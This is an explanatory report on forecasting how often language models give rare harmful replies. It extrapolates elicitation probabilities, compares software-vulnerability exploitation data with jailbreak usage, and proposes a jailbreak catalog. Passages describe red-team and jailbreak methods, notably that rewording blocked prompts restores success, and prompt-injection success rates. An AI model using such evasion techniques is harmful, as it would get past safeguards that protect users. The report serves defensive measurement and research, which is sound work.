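A replay of a million conversations will usually miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. But even a harmless reply can come from a prompt on which the model sometimes fails. A prompt's elicitation probability, f(x) in the prevalence identity, is the chance that one randomly sampled reply to it shows the failure. If the highest of these probabilities rise in a regular way as a test grows, a developer can estimate how high they will get among millions of prompts.

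Many prompts that look safe have a small chance of eliciting a harmful reply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to several small open-weight models. When Llama 3.1 8B always picked the most likely next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. The grader may have flagged some of these by mistake, since more samples give it more chances to err. But the same grader flagged only 18% of the requests for Olmo 3 7B, so false alarms probably explain only a small part of the 74%.

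### Fitting a line to the highest probabilities

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability into a score that rises with it:

ψ(x) = −ln(−ln f(x))

They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

ln(1/n) = a × ψₙ + b

Here ψₙ is the score that one prompt in n exceeds. After estimating a and b by ordinary least squares, the developer can enter a larger n, solve for ψₙ and convert the result back into a probability. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples, justifies this extrapolation. The highest values of many distributions fall close to such a line, known as a Gumbel tail. Jones and colleagues compare the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict the temperature further down.

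Suppose a developer tests the imaginary assistant on 1,000 requests for help with making a nerve agent. One request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has at least 1 in 1,000. The line then has a ≈ −8.0 and b ≈ −22.4, and it gives these values:

| One request in | Has an elicitation probability of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
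| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 180 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 49 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 18 | Forecast |
| 10 million | 1 in 9 | Forecast |

If the developer had sampled only one reply to each test request, the chance of seeing no failures would have been more than 99%. If all requests follow the line, the average failure rate is about 7.7 per million requests. The chance of at least one failure in 100,000 requests is then about 54%, even though the request most likely to cause a failure probably does so only about once in 49 tries.

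### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. Sampling enough replies to all of them would have taken a lot of computation, so in most experiments they calculated the probability that the model would write one particular sentence containing harmful information, or a keyword in it. This takes a single run of the model. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from much larger sets. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

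| What they forecast | Typical error, line | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| The highest elicitation probability | Factor of 47 | Factor of 235 |
| The share of queries above a chosen probability | Factor of 6 | Factor of 4,500 |
| The chance of at least one failure (1,000 test queries) | Factor of 19 | Factor of 330 |

When the number of test queries rose from 100 to 1,000, the typical error in forecasts of the highest probability fell from a factor of about 100 to about 22. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value, so the rest must have missed by far more. In one setting, with 900 test queries and a deployment of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of 10. Forecasts from the line were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for those from the bell curve.

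In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled real replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained the keyword. Forecasts of the highest probability were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5, but they covered at most 10,000 queries. None of the experiments extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. Going from 1,000 test prompts to 100 million would mean extrapolating by a factor of 100,000, and nobody has checked the method over that range.

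### Why red-team prompts break the forecast

The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. In the example, "one request in a million" therefore means one in a million nerve agent requests, not one in a million conversations.

Red-team prompts violate this assumption because people or programs chose them for their ability to cause failures. Suppose a red team adds its ten best jailbreaks to the 1,000 test requests, and the assistant fails on them 60% of the time on average. These jailbreaks have the ten highest scores, so the line depends on them alone, and the forecast treats them as about 1% of all requests. Even without extrapolation, the average failure rate in the test rises from 7.7 per million to about 5,900 per million, nearly 800 times the original rate.

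Leaving out the jailbreaks can make the forecast too low. If someone posts one online and it makes up 1 in 10,000 requests, it adds 60 failures per million requests, about eight times the forecast rate. Yet a random test of 1,000 requests would have a 90% chance of not including it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that their experiments do not cover this.

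A red team can still use the method to predict its own results if it keeps generating attacks the same way. Jones and colleagues used it to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts were right about which option was better 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the two results differed by more than a factor of 100. Always choosing whichever option was better more often would have been right 54% of the time.

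Small changes in wording can also greatly change the failure rate. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For Llama 3.1 8B, they estimated an elicitation probability of about 1 in 8 million for "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" and 28% for the most harmful rewording, which asked for the "leading method to encourage xenophobic stances". A developer who measured only the original request would have a very poor estimate of the failure rate for the whole class of requests.

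To estimate such small probabilities, Angell and colleagues sampled replies from a version of the model altered to comply more readily, then corrected for the alteration with the same kind of weights as in the propensity bound. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling to reach about the same accuracy. However, 10,000 ordinary replies are too few to check a probability of 1 in 8 million. They also used 30% of the rewordings to forecast the highest probabilities in the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. This was an easy test, because most requests had rewordings in both parts and the larger part was only 2.3 times as large as the smaller.

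### When the highest scores don't follow the line

Even random prompts from the right distribution can give a bad forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, trace the error to several causes. A line fitted to only ten scores is noisy, and the usual way of fitting it makes forecasts somewhat too high on average even when the tail is perfectly straight. The tail can also bend, which makes the forecast too high if the scores level off near a maximum and too low if they climb faster than the line. The most dangerous case is a kind of prompt that is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in use, because no way of fitting a line to the other prompts can reveal it.

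The researchers tried the method on real WildChat prompts labeled toxic. They used eleven open-weight models and scored each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the highest probability in the larger set was 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model. These figures overstate the usual error because each comes from the deployment size at which that model's forecast was furthest below the actual value. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

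A larger test doesn't reliably fix the problem. In a similar experiment with one small model, the forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000, so a developer can't correct them with a fixed safety factor.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its highest scores follow the line. They repeatedly split a set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. A model could also become predictable by failing more often, so their main method uses a prompt's score to adjust the model only when doing so would lower that score.

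In one experiment, the model had to keep a password secret while users tried to extract it. A few of the prompts were much stronger attacks that a small test would usually miss. The researchers trained the model on 33 passwords and tested it on 7 new ones. The squared forecast error, measured on a logarithmic scale, fell by a factor of about 60. A typical forecast of the leak probability was off by a factor of more than 50 before training and less than 2 afterward. Training the model only to leak less reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

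The new method also lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, so the improved forecasts were for leaks that would practically never happen. A gentler version lowered that probability by a factor of about 400 and reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4. On the toxic WildChat prompts, the gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. The main method had also improved forecasts on such prompts, but the researchers do not count those runs as evidence because the trained models gave useless replies, often mostly asterisks.

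The advantage over ordinary training was smaller for an agent that had to cross a grid without stepping on traps, where layouts with many traps were rare. Training for predictability reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 14, while ordinary training, which aims only to improve performance, reduced it by a factor of 15. When the researchers also adjusted the forecasts with a correction learned from the training layouts, the factors were 52 for predictability training and 26 for ordinary training.

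Training against a score can make the score less meaningful. The password score covers only the first token of the reply, so a model trained against it could learn to leak the password later in the reply. The researchers checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. The original version leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained version in none.

All the new tasks were of the same kinds as the training tasks. In one test, the small test sets contained only the mildest type of attack and the deployment sets contained the stronger types. Training with this mismatch still reduced the squared error by a factor of about 59, but the training required examples of the stronger attacks, so the result is not evidence that the forecast would hold for an attack nobody anticipated.

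### Estimating one-in-a-billion outputs

Related research estimates the probability of a rare output directly, for inputs from a known distribution. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied very small models that always pick the most likely next token, so only the choice of input is random. They created eight artificial input distributions, such as random pieces of Python code, or "He screamed:" followed by random capital letters and punctuation. In each distribution, they drew every token independently.

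Researchers ran about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution through each model to find the true probabilities of output tokens. They then picked tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, introduced earlier for sampling logs. They search for inputs that produce the chosen token and weight each one by p(x) ÷ q(x), where p(x) is its probability under the input distribution and q(x) is its probability under the search. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can produce an estimate this way if researchers can calculate these ratios. Wu and Hilton could calculate them because they had written the input distributions themselves. For a real product, nobody knows p(x) exactly, and a human red team has no formula for q(x).

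Another method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), estimates the probability without finding an input that produces the output. It runs ordinary inputs through the model, splits the model's internal activations into two components, and combines components from different inputs. This turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the estimate is the share that would produce the chosen token. QLD assumes the components are independent, which may be false. In Wu and Hilton's tests, importance sampling did best, followed by QLD, and both beat ordinary random sampling.

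That ranking depended partly on the scoring. Importance sampling often gives an estimate of zero because its search finds nothing, and Wu and Hilton's scoring rule is undefined at zero. They therefore adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced the rule with one that needs no such adjustment. For a true probability π and an estimate e, the penalty is

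∫ (t − π) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = π to t = e

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets the relative penalties for estimates that are too low and too high. At α = 1.5 the two penalties are about equal, while at α = 2 the penalty for an estimate ten times too low is almost five times the penalty for one ten times too high. When averaging over outputs, the researchers multiply each penalty by π^(α−2), so that the same relative error counts about equally for rare and very rare outputs.

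They also introduced a method, GA-AMLS, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with many random activations, keeps those closest to producing the chosen token, and makes slightly altered copies of them. It repeats the selection and copying until some activations produce the token. If one activation in ten passes at each of eight stages, the estimated probability is 1 in 100 million.

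When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, GA-AMLS did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well as QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a model that might help with chemical weapons may reasonably prefer that bias, but a developer ranking failures by how often they occur would not.

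Parulekar and Liu used the same artificial inputs and small models as Wu and Hilton, and both papers counted only single-token outputs. Real prompts have grammar and context, and harmful replies are much longer than one token. GA-AMLS may also find activations that no actual text would produce. These experiments therefore test estimation methods and don't measure how often any product fails.

### From a failure rate to a number of failures

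In the nerve agent example, 7.7 failures per million requests means about one failure every five years if users send 500 such requests a week, and about four a week if they send 500,000. Extrapolation gives the failure rate for a given type of request, including how high it gets for the worst prompts, but the number and mix of requests have to come from usage data.

A developer could get that mix by drawing its test prompts from real traffic. But if it had to estimate elicitation probabilities by sampling replies, it would get a better estimate of the average failure rate by replaying 10 million different conversations once each than by sampling 10,000 replies to each of 1,000 conversations. Extrapolation is more useful when the developer can calculate elicitation probabilities with little compute or has only a few real prompts. For developers without traffic, Angell and colleagues suggest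 building a user model that generates ordinary prompts and estimating failure rates on those, though the errors of user models described earlier would also affect these estimates.

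## What data on exploited software flaws suggest about jailbreaks

Researchers disclose thousands of software flaws every month, and defenders need to know which ones attackers use. Defenders have years of data on this, while AI companies publish little about how often people use any particular jailbreak. The software figures could help fill that gap, though they may not apply to jailbreaks.

### Four sources of data

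The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives publicly disclosed software flaws a standard identifier, and most estimates of the share of flaws that are exploited use it as the denominator. More than 100,000 new entries had been added in 2026 by mid-November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). Part of the growth comes from changes in record-keeping. From January to April, the code-sharing site GitHub filed 4,313 entries, up from 785 a year earlier, partly because it was adding flaws it had previously listed only under its own numbers (jgamblin, 2026, *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*).

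CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities. The security company runZero explains that the catalog is meant mainly to help prioritize repairs and is not a complete inventory. Trend Micro's *Making Sense of the Vulnpocalypse* reports that CISA added 245 flaws in 2025.

VulnCheck, another security company, keeps a longer list that combines evidence from many organizations. It added 884 flaws in 2025 (VulnCheck, 2026) and 495 in the first half of 2026 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). CISA was the first to report exploitation for only 19 of those 495.

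The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives every flaw on the CVE list a daily score, the estimated probability that someone will try to exploit it in the next 30 days. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, describe how they built the third version:

1. Security companies' sensors record which flaws attackers try to use each day. Any attempt counts, even if it fails or the targeted computer doesn't have the flaw.
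2. The researchers collect 1,477 features of each flaw, such as its age, the company that makes the software, and whether anyone has published code that exploits it.
3. They train a series of decision trees to predict the attempts, with each tree reducing the errors of the earlier ones.
4. They test the model on a later period. The final version learned from data up to October 2022, scored every flaw on December 1, and faced a comparison with the attempts recorded over the next 30 days.

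In that test, 3.5% of all flaws had a score of at least 0.36. Attackers tried 78.5% of these (the precision), and the ones they tried made up 67.8% of all the flaws that attackers tried that month (the recall). The scores were well calibrated, so attackers tried roughly one in five flaws with a score of 0.2. The fifth version, announced in Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, ranks flaws better than its predecessor. When both were tested on the same data from May 2026, the fifth version's ranking scored 0.633 and its predecessor's scored 0.514. Guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

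Anyone can download EPSS scores and compare them with their own evidence. But *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that FIRST, which publishes them, doesn't share the underlying data or the model. EPSS also doesn't predict the number of attacks. A flaw that one attacker tries once in a month counts the same as one that attackers try a million times.

### Why the exploited share ranges from 1% to 6%

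Estimates of the share of flaws that attackers use differ by a factor of about six. The table shows figures from Garrity, from Jacobs and colleagues, from CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*, and from the Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* (2024), a study of the data behind EPSS.

| Flaws counted | Evidence of exploitation | Share |
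|---|---|---|
| Published in 2025 | On VulnCheck's list by the end of 2025 | About 1% (422 of more than 40,000) |
| Published in the first half of 2026 | Number of flaws added to VulnCheck's list in the same months, whatever their age | 1.4% |
| Published by the end of 2022 | Sensors detected an attempt in December 2022 | About 4% (almost 8,000 of 192,035) |
| Published by the end of 2022 | Sensors detected an attempt since July 2016 | 6.4% (12,243 of 192,035) |
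| Published by May 2024 | Sensors had ever detected an attempt | 5.8% (13,807 of 237,687) |

The 1.4% compares the 495 newly listed flaws, many of which were public before 2026, with new flaws only, so it is not the share of 2026's flaws that attackers have used. The ratio peaked at 2.7% in late 2023 and has since fallen because the number of new CVEs grew faster than the number of newly listed exploited flaws. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck listed 10% more exploited flaws than in the previous six months, but the number of new CVEs rose by 45%. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of such figures, shows the two counts side by side without dividing one by the other, partly because more organizations can now file CVEs.

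Recent flaws have also had little time to attract attackers. Zero Day Clock counted 57,883 new CVEs in the first eight months of 2026. If that count is comparable with the 100,000 in mid-November, more than 40% of the year's flaws had been public for less than 12 weeks at that point. According to the Cyentia Institute, half of the flaws that attackers eventually try to exploit are first tried within 139 days of publication. If the flaws from 2025 follow the same pattern, the 1% in the first row would roughly double with time but remain far below 6%.

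Different definitions of exploitation probably explain much of the remaining gap. Sensors detected attempts on 4% of all flaws in one month, because they count failed attempts and attempts on computers that aren't vulnerable. They also can't distinguish attackers from researchers, although Jacobs and colleagues believe researchers account for little of the activity. At the other extreme, *Google* (Greig, 2026), an article on the news site The Record, reports that Google's researchers counted only 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026. Zero Day Clock found 674 new entries across several catalogs in the same period.

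All of these sources miss some exploited flaws. Most sensors detect only the attacks they are programmed to recognize, and they usually sit where a company's network meets the internet, so they are poor at detecting attacks on cars or medical devices. VulnCheck runs real computers with known flaws to see who attacks them. In the first half of 2026, attackers used 61 newly listed flaws against these machines, only 12 of which were in CISA's catalog.

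The capture–recapture formula gives a rough estimate of the total number of exploited flaws. As of 2024, the sensors had detected attempts on 705 of the 1,117 flaws in CISA's catalog. If they detect the same share of all exploited flaws, the total is 13,807 × 1,117 ÷ 705, or about 21,900, which is 9% of all published flaws. This estimate could be too low, because both sources are more likely to include flaws that attackers use widely, or too high, because CISA learns of some attacks that the sensors aren't built to detect.

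### Which flaws attackers use

Attackers try most exploited flaws on very few targets. The Cyentia Institute looked at more than 100,000 organizations and found that attackers had tried half of the exploited flaws on no more than 0.02% of them, and only 4.5% of the flaws on more than a tenth. Exploitation is also intermittent. Sensors had detected an attempt on half of the exploited flaws within the past week, but none on a quarter of them for over a year. Flaws that had been public for more than ten years accounted for 38% of the daily records of exploitation.

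A flaw's severity is a poor guide to whether attackers will use it. The standard severity score, CVSS, rates flaws from 0 to 10, mainly by how easy they are to exploit and how much damage an attack could do. In their December 2022 test, Jacobs and colleagues compared two ways of choosing about 15% of all flaws to repair. The flaws with a CVSS score of at least 9.1 included 33.5% of those that attackers tried to exploit that month, while the flaws with the highest EPSS scores included 90.4%. Attackers tried to exploit about 6% of the flaws chosen by severity, compared with the 4% expected from a random choice.

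Red teams also rate their findings by how harmful the output is and how reliably the attack works. The software data give good reason not to use these ratings to predict how often people will use an attack. A jailbreak that produces excellent instructions for a nerve agent may be used less often than one that produces mediocre erotica, because more people want erotica.

### The argument from software to jailbreaks

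The argument for applying these figures to jailbreaks has two premises:

1. Attackers never use most of the software flaws that researchers disclose.
2. Jailbreaks resemble software flaws in the ways that determine how often people use them.

If jailbreaks resemble software flaws, people rarely or never use most of the disclosed ones. The evidence that most software flaws go unused is strong, since even the estimate of 9% leaves more than 90% unused. It is much more doubtful that jailbreaks resemble software flaws.

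Jailbreaks are easier to use than most software flaws. A CVE entry describes a flaw, but an attacker still needs working code and a computer that runs the affected program. A published jailbreak prompt is already a complete attack that anyone with an account can paste, so it is fairer to compare jailbreaks with flaws that have ready-made attack code. Jacobs and colleagues found that attackers tried 60.5% of the flaws covered by Metasploit, a popular attack toolkit, within a month. But Metasploit's developers presumably choose flaws that attackers care about. VulnCheck found public attack code for more than 10,000 flaws from 2025, and attackers had used at most 422 of those flaws, or about 4%, by the end of the year. Some of the code was AI-generated, and much of that did not work. Depending on the comparison, the software data suggest that people use from 4% to 60% of published jailbreaks.

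A jailbreak may also work on several models, which gives people more opportunities to use it. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected jailbreak prompts that people had shared online during ChatGPT's first year and tested them on six models. Five prompts succeeded 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

A chatbot's developer can block a jailbreak for every user at once, whereas a software company has to release a fix and wait for customers to install it. A typical organization fixes about 15.5% of its open flaws in a month. This delay is one reason attackers still target ten-year-old flaws, so old jailbreaks should fade faster. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues tested succeeded less than 10% of the time.

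But the block was easy to get around. The most effective prompts still worked 48% of the time, and changing 10% of their words raised this to 86%. A central block can therefore stop one wording while people keep using the same technique. Developers of open-weight models can't block anything on copies people have already downloaded.

Many jailbreaks are also interchangeable. An attacker who wants to break into a particular company needs a flaw in software that the company runs, but someone who wants a phishing email can use any jailbreak that produces one. Suppose that 200 published jailbreaks work on the imaginary assistant and are used 2,000 times a week in total, with 5 of them accounting for nearly all of that use. The argument is then correct that most jailbreaks are hardly ever used, since this is true of the other 195, but jailbreaks still appear in 20 of every million conversations.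 Suppose the developer then blocks the most popular one, which people used 800 times a week. If three-quarters of those uses move to other jailbreaks, the total falls by 200, or 10%, instead of the 40% it would fall if none moved.

The share of jailbreaks in use can also fall just because researchers find more of them. If an automated red team adds 10,000 jailbreaks that nobody copies to the 200 in the example, the share in regular use drops from 2.5% to 0.05%, even though the assistant fails as often as before. Garrity identified 1,061 software flaws that people had discovered with the help of AI. Attackers had used 14 of them (1.3%), about the same share as for other flaws.

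### Jailbreak prompts shared online

Studies of shared prompts measure how many jailbreaks are available much better than how often people use them. Shen and colleagues examined 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, the chat platform Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in public datasets. They identified 1,405 jailbreaks, including 131 groups of similar ones. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts. Of these, 79% shared a jailbreak only once, while 28 accounts kept improving theirs for more than 100 days, with an average of nine prompts each.

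The earliest of the five most effective prompts stayed online for over 240 days. This doesn't show how long people used it, because a prompt can stay on a website long after it stops working or people lose interest. A count of posts also doesn't show how many people copied each prompt.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied how the mix of jailbreaks changes over time. AI companies' traffic would have been the best evidence, but privacy restrictions ruled it out, so they used votes from JailbreakChat, a website where people could vote for prompts that worked and against those that didn't. For each day in 2023 with available data, they drew jailbreaks at random in proportion to their net votes. They then added jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' collection and ordinary requests from WildChat.

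A detector trained on the first month of this data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, so most later jailbreaks must have resembled the early ones closely enough for the detector to recognize them. A developer who tracks jailbreaks with a fixed detector would still see a small decline in jailbreaks that isn't real. Retraining the detector every week on its own labels prevented most of the increase in missed jailbreaks. However, the votes are only a rough measure of use, since they don't distinguish a voter who uses a prompt every day from one who never uses it again.

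Many of the jailbreak prompts that people share don't work, and neither does much of the public attack code for software. *PrompTrend* (2025) tested jailbreaks collected from online communities and found success rates ranging from 1.3% for those from GitHub to 2.8% for those from Discord. Attacks hidden in web pages also rarely work. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested instructions that people had planted for AI models to read, and they took effect in 4.2% of trials on small models and 0.6% on closed commercial ones.

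*What Victims Take Away* (2026) comes closer to measuring how people choose which attacks to copy. It studies a game in which players attack each other with prompt injections and can reuse the attacks they receive. Players reused a typical text already in circulation only 0.03% of the time. When an attack had succeeded against them, they were about 9 or 10 percentage points more likely to reuse its text within a week, or roughly 300 times as likely. Over two weeks, 81% of the reuse of successful attacks happened within the first day.

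These rates come from a game in which players are meant to attack others, so they are weak evidence of how often chatbot users copy jailbreaks. Players who receive a successful attack may also differ from other players. But if people mostly copy what they have just seen work, a few jailbreaks will account for most of the use, and a developer who samples one ordinary week could miss a two-day surge.

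### How disclosure changes the rate

Publishing a flaw can change how often people exploit it. In November 2026, VulnCheck published a large batch of flaws in OpenEMR, a program for managing medical records. VulnCheck also put vulnerable copies of the program online, and attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours of the first announcement. Over 23 days, VulnCheck recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws in these copies, all from 12 internet addresses (Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*). None of OpenEMR's flaws was in CISA's catalog.

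The timing suggests that the announcement prompted the attacks, but VulnCheck set up the copies only afterward, so there is no earlier rate to compare. Attackers sometimes know about a flaw before the public does. Of the flaws VulnCheck added to its list in the first half of 2026, 23% showed evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication. Disclosure can't have started the exploitation of those flaws but may have increased it.

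With jailbreaks, disclosure probably raises the number of attempts and lowers the success rate, because the developer learns of the problem too. Suppose that the earlier story about a bank managed by dragons gets a phishing email out of the imaginary assistant 80% of the time. Somebody posts the story online, and the developer blocks it two days later:

| | Attempts | Phishing emails written |
|---|---|---|
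| Week before the post | 3 | About 2 |
| First two days after the post | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Next five days | 3,000 | 0 |

A developer who searched the logs before the post would have concluded that the story hardly mattered, but would have counted 5,000 attempts in the following week, more than half of which failed. Any measured frequency for a jailbreak should therefore be reported with its date, whether the prompt was public, and whether the developer had blocked it.

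If a red team reports the story privately, the developer can block it before anyone copies it. Software companies benefit less from private reports because attackers can study the fix. Google's researchers suspect that attackers now use AI to compare the old and new versions of a program and quickly write code that exploits the flaw that was fixed. Users of a hosted chatbot can't inspect the change, but they can notice that a prompt has stopped working and try other wordings.

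A developer could estimate the effect of disclosure by comparing daily attempts to use each jailbreak before and after its publication, then measuring the change over the same period for similar jailbreaks that stayed private. The comparison would be imperfect, since people are more likely to publish the jailbreaks that work best.

### What a catalog of jailbreaks would have to record

CISA's catalog mainly answers a yes-or-no question, whether attackers have exploited a flaw. The Cyentia Institute argues that "exploited in the wild" means little without data on timing, volume and spread. This is even more of a problem for jailbreaks, because one person pasting a prompt once would be enough for a "yes". A useful catalog would need at least these entries for each jailbreak:

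- **A failure class.** The catalog has to state which rewordings count as the same jailbreak. Otherwise, changing a tenth of the words would create a new entry and make the old one appear to die out.
- **The models and products on which it works**, with the success rate per attempt and the date of the test.
- **Separate dates for the first known use, publication, blocking and last known use.** Zero Day Clock dates its entries by when a catalog first listed a flaw, which may be long after exploitation began.
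- **Weekly numbers of attempts, successes and users**, leaving out the developer's own tests.
- **The number of conversations searched and the recall of the search**, which readers need to turn the counts into a rate.

Outsiders could supply the success rates and publication dates for a catalog of jailbreaks, but only the companies that run the models have data on how often each jailbreak is used. The companies would also need common identifiers, so that a jailbreak that moves from one chatbot to another doesn't look as if it has disappeared. A public catalog that included the prompts would spread them, so it would be safer to publish the counts and share the full text only with developers and approved researchers.

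Once such a catalog covered a year or two, researchers could use it to train a jailbreak version of EPSS. It could predict how much people would use a jailbreak prompt in the next month from where the prompt had been posted, how many votes it had, and whether it still worked on current models. Researchers should test it on months after the training data ends, as Jacobs and colleagues did. If they split the data at random instead, the forecasting model could learn from a jailbreak's later popularity and seem much better at forecasting than it is.
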